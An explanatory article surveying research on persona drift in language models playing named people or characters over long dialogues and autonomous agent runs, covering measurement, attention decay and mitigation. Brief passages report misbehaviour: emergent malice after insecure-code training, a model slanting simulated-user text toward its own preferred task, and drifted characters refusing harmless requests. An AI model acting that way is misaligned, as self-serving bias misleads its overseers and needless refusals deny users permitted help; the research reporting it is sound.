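# Persona drift of simulated individuals across long autonomous agent runs

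## What a simulated individual is and how its drift is measured

A simulated individual is a language model set up to speak, judge and act as one specified person or character. Its persona is the character it enacts, including that character's voice, knowledge, values and habits of judgment. Persona drift occurs when the way the model enacts that persona changes during a run and no new evidence or reason explains the change. Most research on drift concerns chatbots and fictional characters, but drift matters most when a model works alone for a long time.

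Suppose a laboratory tells a model to be a named materials scientist who is known for refusing to believe a result until a second instrument confirms it. The laboratory gives the model her papers and an account of how she argues, and asks it to find out why a batch of battery cells fails early. The model then works unattended, opening data files, running analyses, and starting new ones based on its notes. After three thousand steps, it names a cause. On the first day, it would have asked for confirmation from a second instrument. If it no longer does, and nothing in the data justified the change, the laboratory has a conclusion attributed to her that doesn't reflect her judgment.

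An emulated researcher is a simulated individual meant to do research as a particular real researcher would. Some reasons for building one are modest. *DeepConnect* (2026), a system for finding collaborators in other disciplines, lets users rehearse their questions on a simulated scientist before they write to the real one. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) tests AI agents that do science by pairing them with simulated researchers in place of human collaborators, with the caveat that nothing in how the simulated researchers are built shows that they represent any particular real researcher. The ambitious reason is the inherited-trust argument, that an emulation deserves trust because it behaves as a trusted person would.

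### How a model comes to play someone

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It uses its context, which is all the text it can see, to compute how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one, appends it to the context, and repeats the process. The model retains nothing between calls, as Natangelo (2025) stresses in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a conceptual paper on what an AI system would need to remain the same interlocutor over time. A persona can therefore be stored only in the context or in the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

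*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes what training puts into a model's weights. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of what the speaker believes, wants and sounds like, so it acquires a large repertoire of characters. A later phase, post-training, uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforces the replies that developers want. According to the persona selection model, this refines one character in the repertoire and leaves the rest unchanged. That character is the default assistant, the helpful AI character who answers unless someone asks for a different one.

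Part of the evidence comes from training that generalises in unexpected ways. A model trained to slip security holes into code may later express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes the model more likely to take on the sort of character who would write such code unprompted. The broad malice does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, since doing as asked is no sign of a bad character. Other evidence comes from models' internal activations, where Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction that tracks how close the current character is to the default assistant. They also found this direction in models that had not yet gone through post-training, where it favours human types such as consultants and coaches.

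If the account is right, the materials scientist and the default assistant are the same kind of thing, and the instruction to be the scientist changes how likely the model is to play each character. So does everything else in the context, including thousands of lines of tool output and the model's own earlier replies. Drift is then roughly what we should expect, because the instruction is early evidence about who is speaking and later text keeps adding more. This expectation is an inference from the account, and Marks and colleagues did not test it over long runs.

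They are also unsure how complete the account is. They consider one view in which the model is a neutral engine that runs characters, and another in which it has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to choose and a harmful one it avoids. The model completed the sentence with the outcome that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time, and the pattern held over many variants. Before post-training, the same model split about evenly between the two. The default assistant's preferences had influenced what the model wrote as the user, which is a problem for anyone building a simulated individual.

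Developers usually specify a persona in a system prompt, a set of privileged instructions placed before the conversation. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) describes how to derive a persona from a real researcher's papers. A model analyses each paper for the author's assumptions, ways of framing problems, style of argument, characteristic terms and avoided methods, then condenses the analyses into an instruction that begins "You are a researcher who". Developers can also put samples of the person's writing into the context, or fine-tune the model, which changes its weights through further training on the person's text. Later text in a long run cannot crowd out a fine-tuned persona, but the model may still drift from it, because the default assistant persona also comes from fine-tuning and Lu and colleagues found that conversation alone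 can move a model away from that persona.

To do anything besides write, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that runs its tools, stores its history and builds its context. The model can write a tool call, a request in a fixed format to do something like open a file or run a program. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Each output or tool call is one agent step, and a single user request may lead to hundreds of steps. When the history grows too long, the scaffold may replace it with a shorter summary. This is called compaction. Many models also write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before the answer, and a persona that is vivid in the answer may be missing from the chain of thought.

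### What drifts, and towards whom

Fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the person at a given point in the run. A single score would hide differences between voice, stated views and judgment, because a simulation can match the person on one but not another. Voice is mostly register, meaning tone, hedging and willingness to state a preference. Stated views are the opinions the character gives when asked. Judgment shows in its choices, such as which experiment to run or when to stop. For an emulated researcher, judgment matters most and voice least, but voice is the easiest to measure.

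*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters that differed only in their persona specification. Their humour, framing and tone differed sharply, but they gave substantially the same advice. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap between manner and substance choice by choice. They froze 40 stories partway through, let six models play the characters onward, and interviewed the characters at intervals. The personas held up well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 and a median drift of zero. Then, at 3,846 decision points, they removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, to see what the model would do by default. For three choices in four, the default was already something the persona would accept. The persona demonstrably changed the strength of the action in fewer than one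 in five choices, and in one in six the model held back where the character would have pressed on. A character's interview scores did not predict how much its persona changed its choices.

These people were fictional, and the scale, which ran from giving way to crossing a line by force or deception, measured something different from scientific judgment. Still, an emulated researcher could show the same pattern, answering interview questions perfectly in character but planning experiments much as the default assistant would.

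Stated beliefs and behaviour also shift at different speeds. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) exposed assistants with no assigned persona to up to ten rounds of persuasion. Stated beliefs shifted early, while tool choices that implied a belief kept shifting as the exchange grew longer. The size of one shift did not reliably predict the size of the other. After debates, GPT-5 had shifted by 54.7% in stated beliefs and 40.6% in behaviour; for Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%.

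The best-documented form of persona drift is toward the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found that characters in long dialogues came to resemble the same model with no persona. A persona may also drift toward the other party in the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026) set out to prevent this "echoing", in which one agent takes on its partner's language and stance, in *SPASM*, a framework for generating dialogues between models. A persona may also drift toward a third character whom nobody specified. When Lu and colleagues artificially pushed activations far from the assistant end of their axis, the models often began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style.

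The harm from drift depends on what the simulated individual drifts toward. A researcher who becomes the default assistant at least behaves in familiar ways. One who starts to echo a colleague no longer provides an independent check on that colleague, and one who turns into a third character is hard to predict. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports the argument that a model without a human partner converges on whatever mode its training reinforced most. That would suggest that an individual running alone drifts toward the default assistant, but the argument is about models in conversation and may not hold over three thousand steps of reading files.

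### The instruments

The simplest way to measure a persona is to give it a questionnaire. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviour typical of language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The models described themselves consistently, but the average correlation between their self-descriptions and human ratings of their behaviour was .09. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them. A model's questionnaire answers could therefore stay stable even if its behaviour drifts a good deal.

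Many studies instead use a model judge, a second model that reads the replies and scores how well they fit the character. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 ranked a matching reply above a mismatched one about 99% of the time when the mismatch involved the direct opposite of the profile, but only 78% of the time for near misses, where the reply suited a different trait. Drift presumably consists mostly of near misses. Scoring task framing, stance and style separately raised a Qwen2.5 judge's accuracy on near misses from 69% to 76%. In *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best model identified which character was speaking in 68.8% of cases and people did so in 90.8%, though the test kept only dialogues that another model had found hard. Judges can also share a bias with the models they score. On one trait, responsiveness, Contreras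 found that the models' self-reports correlated .53 with model judges' ratings and .18 with human ratings, so a questionnaire and a judge may agree and both be wrong.

Text statistics avoid the judge. They may be simple counts of hedges or words, or they may use an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. Luo and Laban ask a character the same question before the conversation and again at turn *t*, and define

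drift(*t*) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)),

where A₀ and Aₜ are the two answers and E is the embedding. Zero means that the embeddings point the same way. The number does not show why an answer moved, and an honest change of mind registers just as a lapse does. Similarity can also be hollow. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 writers of product reviews. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to its targets, until an overlap check showed that it had reused phrases and whole sentences from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves. An agent with its researcher's papers in context could score well in the same way.

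Questioning a simulated individual during a run changes the run. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it afterwards. A forked probe avoids this problem. In *ContextEcho*, a benchmark built on long coding sessions, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copy the session at a chosen step, question the copy and then discard it, so the original continues undisturbed. They studied drift from the default assistant's register, but the same technique can measure drift from a named person's. Its weakness is that the question interrupts the work, since their probes begin by telling the model to set the coding task aside. The copy is then answering an interview, and the *ANIMASK* characters did very well in interviews, so good answers may not show how the individual decides while working. Forking at a real decision and removing the persona there, as Zhang and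 colleagues did, comes closer to testing the individual's judgment.

Drift can also be measured from a model's internal activations instead of its text. Lu and colleagues averaged a model's activations while it played each of several hundred roles, averaged them again for the default assistant, and used the difference as a persona direction along which they could place any later reply. This requires access to the model's internals, so they worked with three open-weight models. A worse problem for measuring the drift of simulated individuals is that the role of "researcher" already lies near the assistant end of this direction, and models typically adopted such roles while still identifying as an AI. The direction may therefore show a pirate persona fading, but it can show little of the change when one careful scientist becomes a generic one.

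Any measurement taken late in a run needs a control run of equal length, because long contexts alone degrade a model's output. Ding and colleagues give the model the same probe after a stretch of real session and after meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns, and count the difference in scores as drift. This removes the effect of length but doesn't show what in the session caused the drift, because shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work shifted the register about as much. A study of an emulated researcher also needs a control run of the same project, at the same length, without the persona. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether her late choices differ from what the default assistant would have done.

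### Short tests and long runs

Existing tests of simulated scientists are brief. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system that simulates individual researchers, uses a benchmark covering 200 authors with sixteen questions each, half on facts and half on style. In a factual question, the model receives an author's recent papers and ten summaries, and has to pick the summary of the paper the author wrote next. Role-play tests are often even shorter, with one question and one reply, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues observe. A good score on either kind of test shows that the character is faithful at the start, before it has done any work.

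One of the coding sessions in *ContextEcho* ran to 9,643 agent steps over 1,242 user turns. By the end of a session that long, a persona description would be a tiny fraction of what the model had read and written, most of which would be tool output and the model's own earlier text. In 42 of the 57 sessions that Ding and colleagues collected, compaction had also replaced part of the history with a summary at least once.

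## Two chatbots in conversation: persona loss within eight rounds

The first systematic measurements of persona drift used short conversations between two chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of the same model different system prompts and passed each copy's replies to the other. One copy played the user and opened with a stock question, such as what the other thought of celebrity culture. The other copy was being tested. They talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

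The researchers then went back through the transcript, replaced the user's message at each round with a fixed probe question, and had the tested copy answer it. This is an early form of the forked probe. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, so the method needs no human or model judge. For the system prompt "Always reply in French", the probe asked what the chatbot would do in London as a tourist, and the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

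Across 200 random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gradually stopped following its prompt over the eight rounds. Li and colleagues plot this decline but don't state its size. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k followed its prompts more consistently than LLaMA2, but its stability still dropped by 10%.

The tested copy also took on its partner's persona. When Li and colleagues asked it the probe question written for the partner's prompt, its answers fitted that prompt better as the conversation went on. (Agents in teams also copy each other's roles.) Drift doesn't require a partner with a strong persona, though, because it still appeared when the copy playing the user had no system prompt.

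Most of the 100 prompts in the benchmark describe little of a persona. Many are format rules, such as answering in exactly ten words, and others give the model a fact to remember or a simple trait, such as loving tennis. The closest to a researcher is "a pretentious academic", and the program tests it by asking which synonym for "happy" it would use. The published version of the paper replaced "persona drift" in its title with "instruction (in)stability", which describes the measurement better. A model that stops answering in French has dropped a rule, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would lose a scientist's judgment at the same rate.

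### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in attention, the operation through which a language model draws on earlier text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. To produce the next token, it compares a "query" computed from the latest token with a "key" computed from every token so far. The better the match, the more that earlier token contributes. The weight on token *i* at step *t* is

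α(*t*,*i*) = exp(s(*t*,*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(s(*t*,*j*)), with s(*t*,*i*) = q(*t*) · k(*i*) / √d,

where q is the query, k is the key, d is the number of entries in each, and *j* runs over all the tokens so far. The weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. A model has many attention heads, units that each do this calculation with their own queries and keys. Within one head, the share of attention on the system prompt is

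π(*t*) = Σ α(*t*,*i*), summed over the tokens *i* of the system prompt.

If every token matched equally well, this share would be the prompt's fraction of the context. A 300-token persona would get 10% of the attention in a 3,000-token context and 0.1% in a 300,000-token one. But the weights depend on how well each key matches the query, and the exponential magnifies small differences, so context length alone doesn't determine the persona's share. Suppose all the other tokens in the longer context match equally well. To keep its 10%, the persona needs each of its tokens to have 111 times the weight of any other token, which requires a match score only about 4.7 higher (e^4.7 ≈ 110).

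Li and colleagues tracked π(*t*) through 12 conversations with the smaller LLaMA2-7B and plotted it for one attention head. The share hardly changed within a reply, although every new token made the context longer. It dropped sharply between replies, after the other chatbot had spoken. Further training on human feedback raised the share but didn't stop the decline. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention decay and persona drift occur together. They also measured both in models of different sizes.

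The proof is an attempt to explain the plateaus and drops in an idealised model. This model leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately and treats the final activation, scaled to length 1, as the next token, so every token is a point on a sphere in *D* dimensions. The proof is about cones, which are sets of directions in this space. A convex cone also contains every positive mixture of its directions.

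The first theorem assumes that the system prompt's tokens lie close to a low-dimensional cone, and that each attention head maps directions in this cone back into it. Because attention adds up its inputs with positive weights, every token the model generates also stays close to the cone. This corresponds to the plateau within a reply.

Li and colleagues then add user tokens, drawn at random from the whole sphere. Once there are at least 4*D* + 2 log(1/η) user tokens, the smallest convex cone that contains all the tokens fills the entire space with probability 1 − η. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, *D* is 8,192, so this would take more than 32,000 tokens, about eight times what fits in a LLaMA2 model's context. If user text enlarges the cone only from *d*₁ to *d*₂ dimensions, the original cone's share of the new cone's volume is at most about ε^(*d*₂ − *d*₁), where ε is a number below 1 that sets how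 far a token may stray from the cone. This bound shrinks by a factor of ε with each added dimension.

This argument falls well short of proving that personas drift. It describes which directions are available to the model, and real messages aren't random points on a sphere. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it also ignores where tokens fall within the cone. If it is right, though, outside text such as tool output should do a lot of harm to an autonomous agent's persona over a long run, while the agent's own writing, including its notes, should do almost none.

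### Changing the attention

A more direct way to test the account is to increase the attention on the system prompt and see whether the persona lasts longer. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, which changes the weights while the model is running and needs no retraining. For a chosen *k* between 0 and 1, it sets

α′(*t*,*i*) = α(*t*,*i*) × π(*t*)^*k* / π(*t*) for tokens in the system prompt, and

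α′(*t*,*i*) = α(*t*,*i*) × (1 − π(*t*)^*k*) / (1 − π(*t*)) for all other tokens.

The prompt's share rises from π(*t*) to π(*t*)^*k*, and the weights still add up to 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 1% becomes 10%.

Split-softmax was tested on LLaMA2-chat-70B, with 20 pairings of five prompts, against two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they were compared at equal losses of accuracy. Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the other methods did. It worked best early in the conversation, while repeating the prompt worked better in later rounds.

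So attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it. This partly supports attention decay as the cause of the drift, but boosting attention to the prompt could help even if something else had caused it. Split-softmax also lost its lead in the later rounds, when attention should have decayed most, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

In another early experiment, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) found that larger models drifted more, which attention decay doesn't obviously predict. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal themes from a 1997 psychology study, and compared nine models from the GPT, LLaMA 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen 2 families, partly by questionnaire. They linked the larger models' greater drift to invented personal details. The large models' main topics included a mother and an embarrassing memory,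 while the small models' included being a digital system.

The models in this comparison had no assigned persona, so it measured changes in how the default character described itself. Choi and colleagues then gave personas to the two models that had drifted most, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B, and concluded that a persona may not help reduce drift. The effect of model size is mainly of historical interest, because questionnaires predict behaviour poorly and these models are now old.

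### Copying and competition

Longer conversations also contain more of the model's own replies. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of those replies. They built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns from existing questions and answers. In one set, they edited all the assistant's replies to obey an instruction; in another, they edited them all to break it; and they left a third set unedited. They then asked one more question and checked whether the model's answer obeyed the instruction.

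When the instruction was stated once at the start of a 50-turn conversation, Llama3 70B obeyed it 77.5% of the time if the earlier assistant replies were obedient, 49.3% if they were unedited and 16.1% if they were disobedient. The three kinds of history were almost equally long, averaging 4,700 to 4,900 tokens, so dilution of the instruction can't explain the gap. The model seems to have copied the assistant's earlier behavior, which is evidence against the idea that only outside text does harm.

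Copying earlier replies could even outweigh the instruction. On style rules, such as starting each reply with a certain word, Llama3 70B complied 58% of the time when earlier replies had followed an unstated rule, but only 30% of the time when every user message stated the rule and earlier replies had broken it. Gemma 7B and Llama3 8B showed the same pattern. Gemma2 27B showed the reverse, complying 25% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. Greater size didn't make the problem worse here, although it had for Choi and colleagues. With the instruction stated at the start, Llama3 70B complied more often than Llama3 8B after all three kinds of history.

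Some models mostly stopped following their style rules after a single lapse. Robinette and colleagues put one disobedient reply into an otherwise obedient 50-turn conversation, let the model write the next four replies, and then tested it. Gemma2 27B followed its style rules 1.5% of the time, compared with 59% in the conversations without the lapse. Llama3 70B barely changed, going from 88% to 85%.

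They also tried forcing attention onto the instruction by computing attention separately for the instruction and the rest of the conversation, then mixing the results with a weight of 0.6 on the instruction. In the 50-turn recovery test, this raised Gemma2 27B's overall compliance from 32% to 81%. But it lowered Gemma 7B's from 58% to 39%, mostly because that model began to avoid answering. Simply restating the instruction after a lapse got Gemma2 27B to 76%. Attention clearly matters, but these results don't show that its decay is the cause.

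Robinette and colleagues tested format rules in user messages, without system prompts, on four older open-weight models. If the same thing happens with judgment, an emulated researcher who once accepts a result from a single instrument leaves an example in her history that she may follow in later steps. It is less clear how much such examples affect a full persona, since repetition alone did not displace the persona of an agent called "Paul".

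Competition between an instruction and a habit from training may also contribute to persona loss. The 2026 PNAS Nexus news release *AI fails classic attention test* describes how Patel and colleagues gave models the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. GPT-4o got 91% right on lists of five words, 57% on ten and 15% on forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed stable up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. Results were similar for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

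Length alone doesn't explain these failures either. According to the study's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy remained excellent on long lists when each word matched its ink color. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that accuracy was also nearly perfect on strings of Xs. The models failed when they had to keep suppressing the well-trained habit of reading the word. Patel argues that attention can only weaken such a habit, and that models have no separate mechanism for blocking it.

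The default assistant might displace a persona in a similar way, but the Stroop test involved neither personas nor dialogue. Patel also tells Dolan that few tasks involve such a strong competing response, that more training would probably help, and that models tend to solve the test perfectly when they write code to do it.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The study ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6, each playing a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. After every four turns, the same four models rated 18 symptoms in those turns, for a total between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Models newer than those of 2024 therefore still drift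 within a short chat, although some of the fall could be because the conversation moved to subjects where symptoms would show less.

Leins and colleagues then inserted different kinds of text before some of the student's replies. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed the later decline by 22–27%, and restating the full persona slowed it by 35–38%. The decline slowed by 87% when another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about which behaviours to show more or less.

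On a fixed schedule, the student's score rose by an average of only 0.8 points over stretches that began with a full restatement of the persona, and fell by 5.2 points over the others. Restating the persona just before a reply should have brought the student back if the only problem were that the persona had become too distant in the context. Leins and colleagues suggest that drift may partly be a failure to enact the persona in a particular situation, even when the description is available. However, they didn't measure attention, and each inserted text disappeared after one reply. The tailored instruction also had an unfair advantage because it targeted the symptoms that the judges scored.

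They left out students with mild symptoms or none because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. That finding fits a pull towards the default assistant better than it fits decaying attention to the system prompt, which should affect mild and strong personas alike, though a mild persona also has fewer distinctive traits to lose. If an emulated researcher is pulled the same way, the traits most at risk are those that set her apart from an ordinary helpful assistant, such as the materials scientist's insistence on a second instrument.

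## Fictional characters over a hundred rounds of dialogue

If something pulls personas towards the default assistant, a character in a long dialogue should come to resemble the same model without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this by running each model with and without a persona through dialogues of 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs.

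The experiments used a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight characters, including the conceited hunter Gaston, the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the clueless office manager. The system prompt contained a one-paragraph description of the character and an instruction never to reveal being an AI, even if asked directly. Each model also answered the same questions without a persona, as a baseline.

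The questions came from two fixed lists. GPT-4o wrote the first, an interview that would suit anyone, with questions about childhood, values and favourite books. The second was task-oriented and came from PRISM, a dataset of real people's chats with language models. It included requests for a shortbread recipe, a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon and an explanation of how kidneys work. Each model went through each list in two shuffled orders. Li and colleagues had paired chatbots with each other, but here the questions were fixed, so the character had no partner whose persona it could pick up.

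A model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style, and for in-character consistency, which meant avoiding remarks such as "as a language model". The researchers also used a form of forked probe. They cut each dialogue of *t* rounds at *n* points,

*k*ᵢ = ⌊*i* × *t* / (*n* − 1)⌋, for *i* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1,

and placed each shortened dialogue before a set of separate test questions. With ten cuts, the test questions followed 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 or 102 rounds. One dialogue could therefore serve for hundreds of questions, and no test question affected another.

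### Interviews and tasks

In the task-oriented dialogues, the judge's ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the ratings fell significantly only in the last rounds. From round 14 on, characters doing tasks scored significantly worse than characters giving interviews. The difference remained when Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared dialogues with equal numbers of tokens, so longer replies don't explain it.

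They suggest that an interview keeps the model in its role while task instructions pull it away. The model's tendency to copy its earlier replies may add to this effect. A question about Gaston's childhood produces a reply in character, which then becomes an example for the next reply, whereas a shortbread recipe shows little of his character. The task list also contained a few questions that seem to address the model itself, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?". If the model broke character on one of these, that reply would have stayed in its context for the rest of the dialogue.

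The results were less reassuring on the separate test questions, which covered events in the character's life and expertise the character should have. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and the characters won significantly less often at every cut after the start, from round 11 onward. This time the two kinds of dialogue did not differ significantly. So a character could keep giving a good interview while its answers to more specific questions were already getting worse. Perhaps the interview was easier, since a model can say what Gaston likes to eat without remembering much about him.

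The reliability of these results depends on the judge. One of the researchers rated samples of the same material by hand. The judge's dialogue ratings matched the researcher's exactly 64% of the time and came within one point 94% of the time. Agreement on the character-specific questions was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Every dialogue fit within its model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The longest ran from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and the windows held between 131,000 and a million. Nemotron 49B came closest to its limit, at 73%, while Gemini used less than 9% of its window. The full persona description was therefore available throughout, but the models still stopped enacting it. By the end, the description would have made up less than 1% of the text, and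 the researchers think this dilution is a plausible cause. But dilution alone wouldn't explain why interviews and tasks of equal length had such different effects.

### Why the baseline matters

A falling fidelity score doesn't show whether a character is becoming incoherent, bland, or someone else. To find out, Luz de Araujo and colleagues interviewed the characters with 44 personality questions and had the judge score the answers on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then measured how far, on average, each character's scores were from the character's established profile and from the baseline's profile.

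Over the dialogues, the characters moved away from their own profiles and towards the baseline's. They ended up closer to the baseline after tasks than after interviews, though in most rounds they were not significantly further from their own profiles.

The researchers' analysis of wording makes it less likely that the characters' scores moved closer to the baseline just because the characters became bland. Blandness would have pulled the scores towards the middle of each scale, which could also have brought them closer to the baseline. The researchers used a tool that finds sets of words that distinguish two groups of texts. For Gemini's Gaston, these included "Magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights", while the baseline's included "As an AI". As the dialogues went on, the characters' patterns became rarer and the baseline's became more common. Blandness alone wouldn't make the characters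 talk more like an assistant. After the full dialogues, the tool found 41% fewer patterns that distinguished the characters from the baseline.

Individual answers show the same change. At the start, Gemma 3 27B's Lestat answered a question about killing someone painfully with remarks on pressure points. After 102 rounds of interview, he refused. He also declined to answer when asked what kind of drug crack is, saying, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

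That last refusal is odd because the question is harmless to answer, and reversion doesn't obviously explain the pattern it belongs to. The characters refused harmless requests more often than the baseline assistant did, so if they were reverting to it, these refusals should have become less common. That happened after task-oriented dialogues, but after interviews the refusals became more common, moving the characters further from the baseline. Gemma's Mary Sibley, a scheming witch, at first willingly advised on staging a massacre for a television show, but after 102 rounds she refused to help even with a fictional one. Perhaps a long history of villainous talk makes the next question look more suspicious.

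Reversion may also look like improvement. The characters started out worse than the baseline on general tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary, but caught up during the interviews as their fidelity faded. A laboratory that checked only the quality of an emulated researcher's work might be pleased with the change. The evidence is weak, however. On these tasks, the judge agreed with the human rater barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.12). On strict formatting tasks, which a program scored, the characters stayed behind the baseline for most of the interview and showed no steady recovery.

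Larger models stayed in character better, the opposite of what Choi and colleagues had found for models without an assigned persona. But even the largest models lost significant fidelity, and all of them did worse on tasks than in interviews. These models are from 2025, but newer ones also drift, as when ADHD symptoms faded over the 28-turn conversations of Leins and colleagues.

### Training a model to stay in character

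In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that drift is not a fixed property of language models. They had one model play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner, while another played the therapist, the teacher or the other chat partner. The first model was often inconsistent, even though they reminded it of its role at every step and made it try again when it forgot. They mention simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single turn, and partly blame training from human feedback, which tends to make models upbeat.

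They measured consistency in three ways, each using a model judge J that returns 1 if a reply is consistent with some reference text and 0 if it isn't. For a persona prompt P and replies *r*₁ to *r*_T, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of replies that fit the prompt:

C(prompt) = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, *r*ₜ).

Line-to-line consistency is the share of replies that contradict none of the earlier ones:

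C(line) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), for *t* from 2 to T and all *i* < *t*.

The third measure uses K diagnostic questions, such as whether a patient with social anxiety is comfortable in crowds. After each turn, a model infers the patient's answer *â*ₜₖ from the dialogue so far, and the judge compares it with the answer *a*ₖ that the prompt implies:

C(Q&A) = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(*a*ₖ, *â*ₜₖ).

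These measures can give conflicting results. A model that ignored its persona from the first reply could still have perfect line-to-line consistency by never contradicting itself. Line-to-line consistency also tends to fall with length even if nothing drifts, because each reply has more earlier replies to contradict. Suppose the judge finds a contradiction in 1% of pairs, independently of the others. The tenth reply then has a 91% chance of passing, and the hundredth has a 37% chance. Because all three measures are averages over a whole dialogue, a character who lapses every other turn gets the same prompt-to-line score as one who lapses permanently halfway through. Only the second character has drifted in the sense that matters for a long run, so a study of drift needs the score at each turn as well as the average.

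Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measures as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generated whole dialogues, the judge scored each reply given the dialogue so far, and proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, adjusted the model's weights. The training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. The gains seem to have been uneven. According to Ellmo's *Research Area 10*, a summary by a company that simulates buyers, consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student.

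Ellmo shows that drift depends on how developers train a model, which is enough to answer the objection. Its conclusion that drift is a solvable engineering problem goes further than the evidence. A model judge both supplied the reward and scored the result, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what the judge scores highly, such as frequent mentions of facts in the persona description. The researchers checked their measures against human ratings, which makes this less worrying for simulated patients and students. Doing the same for an emulated researcher would be harder, because the judge would have to recognise her scientific judgment before training could reward it.

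Developers can also reduce drift without retraining. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, reused the eight characters and 100-turn dialogues of *Persistent Personas?* and compared two set-ups. In one, the model had the original persona prompt and the full dialogue. In the other, the system periodically refreshed a stored memory of the persona. Refreshing the memory improved every fidelity score, with the largest gains in style (0.91 points) and knowledge (0.85 points).

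The same paper tested the method in Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, with seven agents playing for 100 turns. Refreshing reduced the drift of GPT-4o-mini's personality scores from 0.036 to 0.008. It helped three of the four models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's drift, which was already low, rose from 0.013 to 0.015.

All of these methods preserve the persona the developer wrote down. Leins and colleagues point out that they can preserve an inaccurate one just as well as an accurate one.

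### Losing track of a shared history

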